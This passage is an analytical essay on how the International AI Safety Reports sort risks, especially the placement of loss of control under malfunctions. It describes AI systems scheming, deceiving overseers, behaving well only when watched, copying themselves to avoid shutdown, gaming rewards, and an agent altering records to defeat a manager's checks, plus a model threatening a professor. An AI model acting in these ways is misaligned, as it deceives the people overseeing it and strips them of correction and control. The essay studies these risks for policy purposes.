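In his note at the end of the interim report, Bengio wrote that the short time available had forced difficult decisions about scope and left many important issues out or covered only briefly. For the next edition he wanted more on the AI divide and the environment, a clearer account of which kinds of AI were in scope, and evidence from companies and a wider range of civil society groups. The interim report had taken no input from the private sector, to avoid conflicts of interest. The note does not mention changing the three categories.

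The page headed "Differing views" contains two entries, both from Ciarán Seoighe of Science Foundation Ireland. He thought the tone was too negative and feared policymakers might conclude that the outlook was bleak whatever they did. He also asked for future editions to assess AI's effects on information, education and democratic processes, and to discuss human rights assessments, whose absence he considered a significant omission.

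Neither entry contains an objection to the classification or to where loss of control was placed. But the page was open only to panel members, so it does not show whether the writers or senior advisers argued about the headings, or whether panel members had objections they chose not to have printed.

### How the first readers used the headings

Several early readers repeated the report's three categories. Landi (2024), in *AI experts 'uncertain' on technology's future, report says* (*The Independent*), listed all three headings but only bias and loss of control under malfunctions. *DSIT releases the interim International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, by the trade association techUK, listed all three malfunctions and noted that the cross-cutting factors "do not fit neatly" into the categories. The Centre for Future Generations' *We have no Science of safe AI* also listed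 all three, and distinguished bias, which was already causing harm, from the "emerging" risk of loss of control.

The British government's web page for Bengio's report is less consistent. It gives biased decisions as the only example of a malfunction and puts loss of control in the same bullet point as systemic risks. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Publication of the International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024), copied that summary and quoted a description of the report as "the closest thing we've got to an IPCC report for AI".

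The government's press release, *Safety of advanced AI under the spotlight*, left out the headings and grouped large-scale unemployment, AI-enabled terrorism and loss of control as "extreme risks". Computer Weekly's *Report highlights disagreement among experts on AI safety* repeated this list, which takes one risk from each category. The interim report's conclusion lists the same three as its worst outcomes, so the report had already sorted risks by severity as well as by category.

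The Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin rearranged the risks more freely. It discussed bias among the well-known risks, used "Malfunctions" mainly for the table of functionality failures, and put loss of control in a separate group with copyright and energy use.

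## The 2025 report: the same scheme, with loss of control defined more closely

The 2025 report kept the interim report's categories of malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Loss of control remained the third malfunction, after reliability issues and bias, but its section grew from about three pages to about ten. The section now had a stricter definition, a distinction between active and passive loss of control, and a list of capabilities that an AI system might need to escape human control.

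### What changed around the three headings

All 16 members of the interim report's writing group stayed for the 2025 report, and 13 people joined them, which may be partly why the headings stayed the same. Companies including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta reviewed the text, whereas the interim report had taken no input from the private sector. The UK government's web page for the 2025 report says that industry and governments had no influence over the content, but also that the Chair and writers included reviewers' feedback "where needed". Presumably reviewers could suggest changes but not require them.

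In his foreword, Bengio explained that the experts had restructured the report to make it more relevant to policymakers. The table lists the main changes to the parts on risk.

| Interim report, May 2024 | 2025 report |
|---|---|
| Disinformation and manipulation of public opinion | Manipulation of public opinion |
| Dual use science risks | Biological and chemical attacks |
| Product functionality issues | Reliability issues |
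| Bias and underrepresentation | Bias |
| Global AI divide | Global AI R&D divide |
| Cross-cutting risk factors, in the risk chapter | General challenges, in the chapter on risk management |
| No section on open-weight models | A section at the end of the risk chapter, outside the three categories |

Some of the new titles fit their categories better. "Dual use science" is a type of research, while the title that replaced it refers to attacks, which are deliberate and so clearly belong under malicious use.

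The 2025 report changed "functionality" to "reliability" and replaced the table of failures. The interim report had borrowed a table that sorted failures by cause, including false claims by the seller. The new table lists three types of bad output: invented information, failures of common sense, and missing or outdated knowledge. In one example, an AI system cited a nonexistent reduced fare for bereaved passengers. The text still attributes failures to users' misconceptions as well as technical limits, but the table now covers only what the AI gets wrong, which is closer to what most people would call a malfunction.

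The International AI Safety Report renamed the cross-cutting risk factors "general challenges for risk management and policymaking". It merged two of the seven technical factors and moved AI agents from last place to first. It said that agents increase the risks of both malicious use and malfunctions, because their main purpose is to reduce human involvement. Agents were also improving quickly. The top score on SWE-bench, a test of software engineering, rose from 2% in October 2023 to 26% by the interim report and 42% by the end of 2024. The report also added a societal challenge, that AI companies might take excessive risks if critical sectors depended on them and they expected a government rescue.

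Because the report moved these factors out of the risk chapter, someone who reads only that chapter will miss the main discussion of competitive pressure, for example, which helps explain why a risk exists. The section on loss of control partly makes up for this with its own short paragraph on competition.

Open-weight models are models whose weights, the numbers that determine their output, anyone can download. Releasing one is a developer's decision rather than a type of harm, and it can affect all three categories:

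- Malicious users can remove the safeguards more easily than they can with a closed model.
- Flaws can spread to the products that other developers build on the model, and nobody can make those developers install a corrected version.
- Smaller firms gain access to technology they could not afford to create, which may reduce market concentration. But the company that released the model may also see its technology become an industry standard, which would strengthen its position.

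Open release is practically irreversible, since even Llama 3.1 405B, a state-of-the-art model at the time, fitted on a USB stick. Bengio reported broad agreement on judging such releases by their "marginal risk", meaning the risk they add to that of closed models and existing technology. He warned that many small increases in risk could add up to a large one. Open release thus meets the interim report's definition of a cross-cutting risk factor, but the 2025 report covers it in the risk chapter, even though it moved the other factors out of that chapter.

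### The words that do the sorting

The glossary of the interim report did not define the three categories or loss of control. The 2025 glossary defines all four terms.

| Term | Key words in the definition |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | "Employing AI to intentionally cause harm" |
| Malfunctioning | Failure "to operate as intended by its developer or user" |
| Systemic risks | "Broader societal risks", "beyond the capabilities of individual models or systems" |
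| Loss of control scenario | AI systems operate "outside of anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining control" |

Whether an event counts as malicious use or a malfunction depends on what people intend. The definition of loss of control does not mention intentions, so an event that meets it may or may not be a malfunction, depending on how people lost control.

The phrase "developer or user" also broadens the category of malfunctions. Suppose a user tricks a chatbot into explaining how to commit a crime, although its developer trained it to refuse such requests. The chatbot does what the user intends but not what the developer intends, so under the glossary's wording this is a malfunction as well as malicious use. The executive summary still introduces malfunctions with the interim report's sentence about users who have no intention to cause harm, which suggests a narrower category.

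Even a developer's intentions can be hard to determine. Google's Gemini produced pictures of ethnically diverse German soldiers in the Second World War, possibly because its developers had tried to ensure racial diversity in its images. If so, they got the diversity they had asked for, but in a case they had not considered. The report discusses this example under bias, which its glossary defines as "systematic errors" that favour certain groups or worldviews. Defining bias as an error helps explain why a model that faithfully reproduces its training data might count as malfunctioning.

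Bengio does mention one practical link between the three malfunctions. He writes that if researchers could explain why an AI system made a decision, they could better manage problems ranging from bias and factual errors to loss of control.

### Outside anyone's control

In the interim report, loss of control meant that society could no longer meaningfully constrain AI agents, even when they were clearly causing harm. The new definition does not mention harm, so an AI system that nobody can stop counts even if it has done no damage yet. It also requires that the system be outside *anyone's* control, so a powerful AI system commanded by a criminal gang would not count, even if the rest of society could not restrain it. Finally, there must be no clear way to regain control, which excludes an agent that misbehaves briefly before an engineer shuts it down.

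The report then distinguishes passive from active loss of control. In the passive version, people may stop overseeing AI systems because the systems' decisions are too fast, complex or opaque to check, or because they trust the systems. Competition can make this worse, since a company or government that insists on checking everything may fall behind its rivals. In the active version, AI systems might hide what they are doing or make themselves hard to shut down.

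The British government's discussion paper for the Bletchley summit had already covered both people giving up control and AI systems taking it, and the interim report had listed pressure to delegate decisions among the causes of loss of control. The 2025 report was the first in the series to name the two versions and show them in a diagram. According to the diagram's caption, the field has no standard terminology, and others distinguish sudden, "decisive" scenarios from gradual, "accumulative" ones.

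The diagram also divides active loss of control by whether someone designed or instructed the AI to undermine control. The resulting three versions of loss of control can be compared with the glossary's definition of malfunctioning.

| Version | What happens | Does the AI fail to operate as intended? |
|---|---|---|
| Passive | People delegate decisions and stop exercising oversight | Not necessarily |
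| Active and intentional | Someone designs or instructs an AI system to resist control | Not from that person's point of view |
| Active and unintentional | A misaligned AI system resists control | Yes |

Only the unintentional active version clearly fits the definition. Researchers have also studied this version most, and it takes up most of the section. This probably explains why the report places all loss of control under malfunctions, although the report does not give a reason.

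The 2025 report covers passive loss of control in only one paragraph before turning to the active version, and later notes that the passive version has received "particularly limited study". But research on "automation bias" gives the concern some support. It has found many cases of people complacently following the recommendations of automated systems, including systems much simpler than general-purpose AI.

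### What an AI system would need to be able to do

According to the 2025 report, the likelihood of active loss of control depends mainly on whether AI systems will become capable of undermining human control and whether they would use those capabilities.

For the first question, he lists ten capabilities that researchers, often at leading AI companies, had proposed as relevant. An AI system might need to:

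- carry out long plans on its own, using tools and delegating tasks
- create false beliefs in others
- find ways to achieve its goals that evade oversight, which researchers call "scheming"
- predict what people believe and want
- use information about itself and its situation, such as how people can modify it
- persuade people
- copy itself and adapt to new circumstances
- improve itself or develop other AI systems
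- carry out cyberattacks
- do research and develop technology in many fields.

These descriptions concern only behaviour and do not imply that an AI system is conscious or thinks as people do. A system would not necessarily need all ten to escape control, and experts did not know which combinations would be enough. A system with access to critical infrastructure might need less skill than one in a closed test environment, while better safeguards would raise the skill required. AI progress could itself help people build such safeguards.

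Experts agreed in January 2025 that existing systems could not pose a meaningful risk of active loss of control. But the systems had begun to show rudimentary forms of some of the ten capabilities. Before releasing its o1 models, OpenAI tested them for all ten or had others do so. One outside research organisation concluded that o1 had the basic capabilities for simple scheming. Bengio described overall progress since the interim report as modest. He noted that researchers lacked widely accepted tests for many of the capabilities and disagreed about how to interpret some results.

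The forecast depended on the speed of progress. If AI advanced extremely rapidly, it could not be ruled out that AI would become capable of undermining control within several years. Otherwise, this was unlikely. Work on the report ended on 5 December 2024, and between then and publication OpenAI announced the results of a stronger model, o3. Bengio wrote in an added note that the pace of progress might remain high or even accelerate, and that the new results were relevant to several risks, including loss of control.

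### Why it might use those capabilities

An AI system that could escape human control would not necessarily do so, but it might if someone told it to. Bengio quotes a founding figure of modern machine learning who argued that AI could displace humanity and that "we should not resist succession". Others might want to cause harm, or to protect an AI system from outside interference. If safeguards were poor, one person with a sufficiently capable system could instruct it to resist interference and ignore any later requests, including their own. There was little evidence on how many people would want to do this, and little research on preventing it.

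The interim report gave only one sentence to people who wanted to develop uncontrolled agents. In the 2025 report, one of the two main routes to active loss of control is that someone causes it deliberately. That makes the overlap with malicious use more obvious, at least when the person's aim is to cause harm. Someone who believes that AI should replace humanity is harder to classify.

The other reason is misalignment. An early version of a leading language model told a philosophy professor that it could blackmail, threaten, hack and expose him. It could not carry out these threats, but no one had intended it to make them. It is unclear whether such failures are early signs of more serious ones.

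In one experiment, people with limited time rated an AI system's summaries. The system learned to write summaries that were increasingly convincing but also increasingly false, some with invented quotations that the raters believed were real. This is an example of "goal misspecification", in which the feedback does not match what the developers want. This problem might grow as AI takes on tasks that people find harder to judge. But human feedback had greatly reduced some unwanted behaviour, such as offensive output, and there was some evidence that AI could help people give faster or more accurate feedback.

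An AI system can also draw the wrong lesson from correct feedback, like the agent that learned to run to the coin's usual spot. Bengio compares a more worrying version to a dog whose owner scolds it for jumping on the sofa. The dog may learn to stay off only when the owner is home. An AI system that could tell when people were watching might likewise behave well only then. Researchers call this "deceptive alignment" and had studied it mainly in artificial settings. One study found that standard safety techniques could not easily detect and correct some forms of it, but there was little evidence of how often it would arise in practice. More varied training examples usually help AI systems learn the right lesson, so the overall trend was unclear.

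Bengio also returns to the mathematical arguments that a system pursuing almost any goal has a reason to avoid interference. In one researcher's example, even a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee can't do so "when you're dead". Some of the key mathematical models assume, for simplicity, that a system is equally likely to learn any possible lesson from its training, which Bengio calls wrong. He adds that researchers cannot directly observe the "goals" of a general-purpose AI model and do not understand the concept well.

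### From "low" to "modest" likelihood

In both editions, some experts consider loss of control implausible, others consider it likely, and a third group falls in between. The description of this third group changed. The interim report says these experts see "low-likelihood risks that deserve consideration due to their high severity", while the 2025 report says they see a "modest-likelihood risk that warrants attention due to its high potential severity".

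"Modest" sounds more likely than "low", but the passages give no probabilities, no count of the experts in each group and no reason for the new word. The change could reflect new evidence, different experts or an editor's preference. The 2025 executive summary also refers to loss of control "within the next several years", while the equivalent sentence in the interim report has no time limit. If the time limit was meant literally, the change is larger than the new word alone suggests, because a modest chance within several years is a stronger claim than a low chance at any time.

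Other passages changed in the same direction. The interim report mentioned catastrophic harm, and the 2025 report adds that some experts take the risk of human marginalisation or extinction seriously. In 2024, Bengio pointed out that a public statement about the risk of extinction did not explicitly mention loss of control. In 2025, he wrote that loss of control was among the concerns that had led people, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, to sign that statement. Both can be true, but the 2025 wording encourages readers to treat the signatures as evidence about loss of control, which the 2024 wording had discouraged.

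The 2025 report is also firmer about the need to prepare. The 2024 report considered it unclear whether solving the problem would take many years of preparatory work. The 2025 report states that, if the risk is substantial, reducing it will require substantial work in advance. If AI advanced extremely rapidly and often hid its misalignment, governments that waited for clear evidence might not have enough time to do that work. But preparation has downsides too, and the risk might never materialise.

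People who relied on short summaries learned little of this. Global Relay's trade-press account, *First international AI safety report says our choices and judgment are key*, lists loss of control after reliability issues and bias, but describes only reliability issues in any detail.

### Privacy, another hard case

Like loss of control, privacy could have gone under a different heading. The 2025 report classed it as a systemic risk but divided it into three groups of risks, most of which look like malfunctions or malicious use. The 2026 report dropped the separate section on privacy.

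"Training risks" arise when a model memorises personal data and later reveals it. "Use risks" arise when an AI system handles private information while in use. For example, a doctor's AI assistant might read a patient's medical record and then search the web for advice, which could leak details from the record to someone else. If neither the developer nor the user intended the leak, it fits the glossary's definition of malfunctioning.

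"Intentional harm risks" come from "malicious actors" who use AI to invade someone's privacy. They might use it to recognise a person's writing style across several websites, or to work out someone's drug use or sexual preferences from a text even after the obvious identifying details have been removed. For more on deepfakes, Bengio refers readers to the section on fake content, under malicious use.

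Some privacy problems involve neither malicious use nor a malfunction. For example, a person may post a photograph of a friend on Facebook, and a developer may then train a model on it without the friend's consent. The model can work as intended, and nobody has to intend harm. Bengio also briefly mentions that capable AI could make it necessary to prove online that one is human, which might lead to mass identification and surveillance. This is a systemic risk because it would come from AI's general presence online rather than from a fault in one system.

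The glossary doesn't resolve the difficulty. It describes systemic risks as lying beyond the capabilities of individual models, but memorising data and inferring personal details are capabilities of individual models. The same entry still lists privacy infringements as an example of a systemic risk, so in effect privacy is classed as systemic because it is on that list, not because it fits the definition.

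The 2025 report seems to have classified loss of control by its most prominent form. If it had done the same with privacy, privacy would probably have been a malfunction. Leaks account for much of the first two groups of privacy risks, and many of the remedies are technical. Developers can remove personal information from training data, or use "differential privacy" to limit how much a model learns from it.

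The heading could therefore mislead someone choosing safeguards. In the chapter on risk management, Bengio recommends several independent layers of defence, so that if one fails the others may still work. He says this approach suits accidents, malfunctions and malicious use, but warns that it is generally not enough for complex systemic risks. A leak of medical records from a hospital's AI system is the sort of accident that layered defences are meant to prevent, but a reader who went by the headings might conclude that they are a poor way to protect those records.

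## The arguments over filing loss of control under malfunctions

Neither the interim report nor the 2025 report explains why it lists loss of control under malfunctions, so anyone defending the choice has to reconstruct the argument from the reports' definitions and the contents of their sections. The argument is good for an AI system that resists human control when nobody intended it to. It is much weaker for a system that someone deliberately frees from human control, and it fails for societies that gradually hand decisions over to AI that works well.

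### The case for the placement

Suppose a company's AI agent copies itself to outside servers so that nobody can shut it down, and neither the company nor its users wanted this. This isn't malicious use, because no person intends harm. It is hardly a systemic risk either, since Bengio describes systemic risks as lying "beyond the capabilities of individual models", and this danger comes from what one system can do. That leaves malfunctions, though the argument assumes that there should be only three categories.

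A better argument is that loss of control may be the severe form of a problem that already exists. Bengio notes that the misalignment of current systems may be an early sign of worse problems. A chatbot that flatters its users because flattery earned good ratings has a fault in its training. A future agent that deceives its overseers because deception earned good ratings would have the same fault but be far more dangerous. If loss of control had its own category, the report would separate the mild and severe forms, and readers could miss the connection.

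Developers also use some of the same methods against both. Bengio ends the 2025 report's sections on bias and on loss of control by referring readers to the same pages on assessing risks and monitoring AI systems. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) covers system evaluations and loss-of-control assessment in one chapter. This chapter is weak support, because it also covers AI's downstream impact and has a separate section on loss of control.

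The shared methods may also work less well against loss of control. A model that makes up citations will do so in tests as readily as in actual use, but a system that can tell when people are watching might pass every test and misbehave afterwards.

The heading "malfunctions" may have suited an expert panel that disagreed about how likely loss of control was, though no document confirms this. Experts who expect loss of control and experts who find it implausible can both accept the word, because it doesn't imply that AI systems will one day turn on people, as a title such as "rogue AI" would.

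### Is a system with the wrong goal broken?

An AI agent that resists shutdown might plan well, use its tools correctly and make no factual errors, all while pursuing a goal nobody wanted it to have. It seems odd to call such a system broken. Similarly, a navigation app might guide a driver flawlessly to Newport in Wales when the driver wanted Newport on the Isle of Wight, and an engineer who inspected the app would find that every part worked.

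The 2025 glossary answers this by defining malfunctioning as a failure to operate as the developer or user intended, so a system can malfunction however competent it is. That settles how to use the word, but incompetence and a wrong goal still differ in practice. Developers can often reduce ordinary errors by making a model more capable, whereas greater capability makes a system with the wrong goal more dangerous. Such a system might also interfere with engineers' attempts to fix it, unlike an ordinary bug. Someone who took "malfunction" in its everyday sense might expect the next version of the product to solve the problem.

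Readers have understood the word "malfunction" in different ways. According to *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) from ITU, the UN agency for digital technologies, malfunctions arise from unforeseen technical failures, biases in training data or a poor understanding of what a system can do. This describes reliability issues and bias well, but it covers an agent that resists shutdown only if a wrong goal counts as a technical failure. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* defines malfunctions more widely, as cases where AI systems "fail or operate outside intended parameters". Knott's slides, *2025 AI Safety Report*, describe the category without the idea of failure, as "Unintentional harms arising from use". That would have been a more accurate heading for most of what the category contains, because it doesn't imply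 that anything has broken.

### Setting an AI loose on purpose

Knott's phrase would still not cover someone who deliberately releases an uncontrollable AI. The 2025 report treats such a release as one of the two main routes to active loss of control. If the person wants to cause harm, the release exactly fits the glossary's definition of malicious use.

There is still a reasonable case for keeping deliberate and accidental loss of control together. Once an AI system has escaped, people face the same emergency whatever started it, and need the same ability to find the copies and shut them down. Investigators might not know at first whether someone had instructed the system to escape. If both kinds stay under malfunctions, a cross-reference from the pages on malicious use would be enough.

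But preventing a deliberate release requires different measures. Better training can correct a goal that developers gave a system by accident, but it does much less against someone with full access who wants the system to resist control, since that person could retrain it. Developers would have to protect their models from theft and limit who can use the most capable ones, much as they would to stop someone from building a weapon. These measures belong under malicious use, and a government department responsible for crime or terrorism might never look for them under malfunctions.

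### Losing control to AI that works

The most serious objection is that people could lose control even if every AI system did what its developers and users intended. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, January 2025) gives the fullest version of this argument. It was published too late for the 2025 report, whose writing period had ended in December 2024.

Kulveit and colleagues start by asking why economies, states and cultures serve people as well as they do. Part of the answer is that people deliberately steer them, for example by voting, striking or boycotting companies. A less obvious part is that these systems need people to function. Someone in a rich country can reliably buy a cup of coffee because farmers, logistics workers and baristas earn money by supplying it, and because the customer has earned money through useful work too. In the United States, consumer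 spending makes up about 70% of GDP, and labour has received around 60% of GDP for over a century.

If AI did most of this work better and more cheaply, money would no longer flow mainly to workers, and companies would have less reason to produce what people want. A state funded by taxes on AI profits would have little incentive to represent its citizens. Strikes would lose their force because employers could operate without the strikers.

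Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to drive the change. A company that insists on close human oversight may lose out to one that lets AI decide. People may also stop training for jobs they expect AI to take, which would make the switch to AI more necessary. And the economy, the state and culture are poor checks on one another, because companies that grow rich by replacing workers can use the money to influence laws and public opinion.

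People might not notice for a long time that they are losing control. In what Kulveit and colleagues call "relative disempowerment", people stay wealthy, perhaps through government payments, but have less and less say over what the economy produces. In "absolute disempowerment", AI systems outcompete people for land, energy and raw materials until many can't afford basic needs. Neither outcome requires a sudden leap in AI capabilities or an AI that seeks power. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that aligning individual systems with their designers' intentions isn't enough to prevent disempowerment.

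If that conclusion is right, passive loss of control is not a malfunction by the 2025 glossary's definition, because the AI systems operate as intended. The definition doesn't fit the economy either, because an economy has no developer whose intentions it could fail to meet. The usual remedies for malfunctions would also not help much. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes gradual loss of control as unintentional, like most malfunctions, but caused by many agents and without a single defining event. Much of the risk management would therefore have to happen downstream, by managing how society adopts AI and making sure people's needs are met.

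*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises two accounts of gradual disempowerment, including the one by Kulveit and colleagues, and argues that such accounts assume uninterrupted progress in AI. This criticism bears on how likely the scenario is but not on how to classify it, because even an implausible scenario would be a systemic risk if it came from the way a whole society used AI.

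A defender of the placement could reply that the passive form does sometimes involve malfunctions, as when officials trust an AI system so much that they stop noticing its mistakes. This is true, but the mistakes don't cause the loss of control, because the officials would have given up just as much control to a system that made none. The 2026 report in effect accepts the objection by covering the passive form under systemic risks.

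### An extreme risk among everyday errors

Critics could object that grouping loss of control with reliability issues and bias makes a possible catastrophe look like a product defect or, conversely, that it makes speculation look as well founded as the evidence of bias in hiring tools.

Both views of the risk had supporters before the interim report. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside gave rogue AIs a category of their own, while Raji and colleagues thought it far too early to worry about them. Both groups were writing about the risk itself, not its place in Bengio's scheme.

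Bengio writes that all three categories contain both risks that have already materialised and risks that might do so in the next few years. Malicious use, for example, includes both voice-clone fraud and biological attacks, and systemic risks include both the energy consumption of data centres and mass unemployment. An objection to this mixture under malfunctions therefore applies to the whole scheme.

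The 2025 report also sorts risks by how well established they are. In its key findings, Bengio separates harms that are "already well established", such as scams, biased outputs and reliability issues, from risks for which evidence is "gradually emerging". The second group includes loss of control, large-scale effects on jobs, and AI-enabled hacking and biological attacks. A reader of these findings would be unlikely to think that loss of control was either trivial or proven. Even a short summary can keep this distinction. ASIS International, an association for security professionals, began its description of the 2026 report's malfunctions with invented information, faulty code and misleading medical advice, but called loss of control "hypothesized".

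Sorting by severity would not have produced a neat category either, because a chapter on extreme risks would have needed parts of all three categories. Bengio points out that loss of control need not be catastrophic, and that malicious use or dependence on a few AI systems could lead to catastrophe without loss of control.

So the complaint applies mainly to people who see only the list of headings. The order could easily mislead them. Marking loss of control as hypothetical in the heading would have helped and taken little effort.

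### Roel Dobbe's critique

A week after the 2025 report came out, Dobbe (2025) criticised the assumptions behind its malfunctions category in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*. Dobbe, of Delft University of Technology, works in system safety, the engineering discipline that treats safety as a property of a whole system, including its people and organisations. Several of his objections affect whether loss of control belongs under malfunctions, though he doesn't discuss that question.

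He argues that people who work on AI safety confuse safety with reliability. Engineers can measure the reliability of a single component, such as an AI model, but its safety depends on where and how people use it. High reliability is not sufficient for safety, because someone can use an accurate facial recognition system to persecute a minority. It is also not necessary for safety. An AI model for aviation may get the weather wrong without endangering anyone, because real-time measurements correct its forecasts and pilots train for sudden changes.

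The same reasoning applies to loss of control. An agent that reliably pursued the wrong goal would be more dangerous than one that kept making mistakes. Even a misaligned agent might do little damage if it had no internet access and people had to approve each of its actions.

The best reply is that the 2025 report treats safety as more than reliability. Facial recognition used for persecution would come under malicious use, a separate category. On loss of control, Bengio writes that the capabilities an AI system would need depend on the safeguards around it and on what it can access, which is close to Dobbe's view. Dobbe also welcomes the discussion of system safety in the risk management chapter, though he regrets that the executive summary omits it.

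But the reply doesn't cover the report's definitions. As Dobbe points out, the glossary defines a system as one or more AI models combined with components such as user interfaces and content filters. This definition leaves out the people who operate the system. The glossary also defines safety mainly as avoiding harmful outputs. With these definitions, readers will tend to look for the cause of a malfunction in the software, even when the cause is a company that gave an agent too much access.

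Dobbe also asks whose intentions matter when the 2025 report describes harm as "unintended". The report introduces malfunctions by referring to users who mean no harm. But users often can't recognise a fault in advance, while developers can foresee it once they know it occurs in practice. Dobbe thinks developers and the organisations that deploy AI should then be responsible for preventing the harm. Otherwise the user may become a "moral crumple zone", a person who takes the blame for a system's failure.

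One reply is that foreseeing a harm is different from intending it. A tyre manufacturer knows that some of its tyres will burst, but it doesn't want them to. The glossary mentions developers' intentions as well as users', and the report is not allowed to recommend policies, including on who should pay for the damage. So "unintended" is accurate. The word can still sound like an excuse, more so for loss of control than for an invented citation, because the 2025 report explains how training could produce a system that resists its developers. If a company's system then did so, the company could hardly claim that nobody had foreseen it.

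Dobbe's third complaint is that the 2025 report lists its risks without considering how complete the list is or explaining how the writers chose them. He is right about this. The UK Government's rules made the Chair responsible for the content, Bengio acknowledged gaps in the interim report, and the 2026 report describes its categories as "not exhaustive", but none of this explains why loss of control is listed where it is while other risks are absent.

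His broader conclusion is that "safe general-purpose AI" is a contradiction in terms. He borrows an argument from Nancy Leveson, a pioneer of system safety, that the most serious software problems arise when nobody understands what the software should or shouldn't do. Engineers can check a car's brakes against a specification, but nobody can write an equally complete one for a chatbot that answers questions on any subject, so it is often unclear what counts as a malfunction. This is less of a problem for loss of control than for everyday malfunctions, because people may disagree about what an unbiased answer would be, but few developers intend their product to prevent them from switching it off.

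### How the MIT AI Risk Repository sorts the same risks

Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024) describe a more systematic way of choosing and sorting risks in *The AI Risk Repository*. The 2026 version of their database contains 1,725 risks from 74 documents, and they published their search method and criteria for including documents. They classify each risk in two separate ways rather than putting it under a single heading. The first classification is by cause, and records whether a person or an AI causes the harm, whether the harm is intentional, and whether it happens before or after deployment. The second is by type of risk, with seven domains divided into 24 subdomains.

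The repository's classification of risks partly matches Bengio's. It puts "AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values" and "Lack of capability or robustness" in the same domain, "AI system safety, failures & limitations", but puts the other risks that Bengio classes as malfunctions in different domains. For each subdomain, the table gives the percentages of entries that present the risk as caused by AI, as intentional, and as unintentional. Entries that don't present AI as the cause attribute the risk to people or to people and AI interacting, or leave the cause unclear. Entries counted as neither intentional nor unintentional allow for both or don't specify.

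| Subdomain | Domain | Caused by AI | Intentional | Unintentional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI pursuing its own goals | AI system safety, failures and limitations | 74% | 52% | 14% |
| Lack of capability or robustness | AI system safety, failures and limitations | 66% | 5% | 72% |
| False or misleading information | Misinformation | 87% | 9% | 58% |
| Unfair discrimination and misrepresentation | Discrimination and toxicity | 71% | 2% | 78% |
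| Loss of human agency and autonomy | Human-computer interaction | 24% | 13% | 39% |

Slattery and colleagues call an outcome "intentional" if it is an expected result of pursuing a goal, including an AI's goal. In this sense, the AI intentionally causes the outcome in 51% of the entries on AI pursuing its own goals, and a person does in only 1%. The literature thus usually presents this risk as an AI succeeding at something, and presents lack of capability as an accident. This supports the objection that a system with the wrong goal isn't broken, even though the repository puts both risks in the same domain.

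The percentages describe how people have written about these risks, not how often they occur. The coding also depends partly on judgement. According to the AI Risk Repository's *Repository Updates* (2024), a single author extracts and codes the risks in each update, and Slattery and colleagues have not formally tested whether outsiders would classify them the same way.

Slattery and colleagues also list the subdomains they found in each document. In their list for the 2025 report, lack of capability replaces the interim report's "Overreliance and unsafe use". This is most likely because the section on "product functionality issues", which was largely about misinformed users, became one on "reliability issues". If so, the interim report's three malfunctions fell into three different domains and those of the 2025 report fell into two, so by this measure the new section made the category slightly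 more coherent.

The AI Risk Repository's coders did not find "Loss of human agency and autonomy", the natural subdomain for passive loss of control, in either edition of the report, although both editions discuss people delegating decisions to AI. This may be because of where Bengio put the discussion. The repository's coders classify risks as the source presents them, and choose one subdomain when several would fit. A coder who found a few lines on delegation inside a long section on AI systems escaping control would probably have recorded only the escape. If so, the placement made the passive form harder to find in a database meant for policymakers and auditors.

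A scheme with three similar headings can leave out active loss of control. In 2023, Maham and Küspert of the think tank Stiftung Neue Verantwortung divided the risks of general-purpose AI into unreliability, misuse and systemic risks. Slattery and colleagues found nothing in Maham and Küspert's report about AI pursuing its own goals.

### Four cases

The table applies the scheme to four hypothetical cases. The right-hand column gives the heading that best fits each case under the 2025 glossary's definitions.

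| Case | What happens | Best heading |
|---|---|---|
| Invented citation | A chatbot gives a lawyer a court case that doesn't exist | Malfunctions |
| Gamed objective | An AI agent rewarded for closing customer complaints closes them without solving anything | Malfunctions |
| Deliberate release | A man tells an AI to copy itself and ignore all later orders, including his own | Depends on who he is and what he wants |
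| Slow hand-over | Government offices let accurate AI systems make more and more of their decisions | Systemic risks |

The invented citation is the easiest case to classify as a malfunction, since neither the lawyer nor the developer wanted it. But even here the category depends on people's intentions rather than the chatbot's output. If the lawyer had asked for a fake citation to deceive the court, the same citation would be malicious use.

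Filing loss of control under malfunctions works best for cases like the complaints agent. At first the agent is just a bad product that does well on the company's statistics. If a manager starts to check closed complaints and the agent learns to alter the records so that the checks find nothing, it is undermining oversight, though the manager can still turn it off. If a much more capable version made itself impossible to turn off, that would be loss of control. Nobody intended any of these stages and the same mistake in the reward caused them all, so it makes sense to discuss them under one heading.

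The case of a man who deliberately releases an AI is harder to classify. While the AI obeys him, someone controls it, so there is no loss of control by the 2025 definition, however much damage it does. Loss of control begins when it no longer obeys him and nobody else can stop it. If he wants to hurt people, the release is malicious use. It is not malicious use if he believes AI should be free and expects no harm. In that case the AI has done what he intended, so it has malfunctioned only if its developer intended something else. If he is also the developer, the case is neither malicious use nor a malfunction. It isn't a systemic risk either, because it involves a single system.

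In a slow hand-over of control, an office that pays benefits might first use AI to draft its decisions, then to make the routine ones, and finally to handle appeals. Each step would reduce costs and errors. If only one office did this, it could hire back experienced staff to regain control. If every office had done it for twenty years, there might be none left to hire. Testing any one office's AI would find nothing wrong, because it would still work as well as before.

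## The 2026 report: fewer risks under the same three headings

Between the 2025 and 2026 reports, the project published two short Key Updates, neither of which sorted risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. The three headings returned in the February 2026 report, with eight risks under them instead of 13. Loss of control was one of two malfunctions, and its section covered only AI systems that actively undermine human control. The report covered people gradually giving up control under systemic risks.

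### Two updates without the three headings

The First Key Update, published in October 2025, divides risk into biological risk, cyber offence and defence, AI companions, labour market risks, and "monitoring and controllability". Bengio and colleagues chose areas with significant new evidence since late 2024, so they weren't proposing a new classification. But they gave the problem of controlling AI its own heading, at the same level as biological weapons and jobs.

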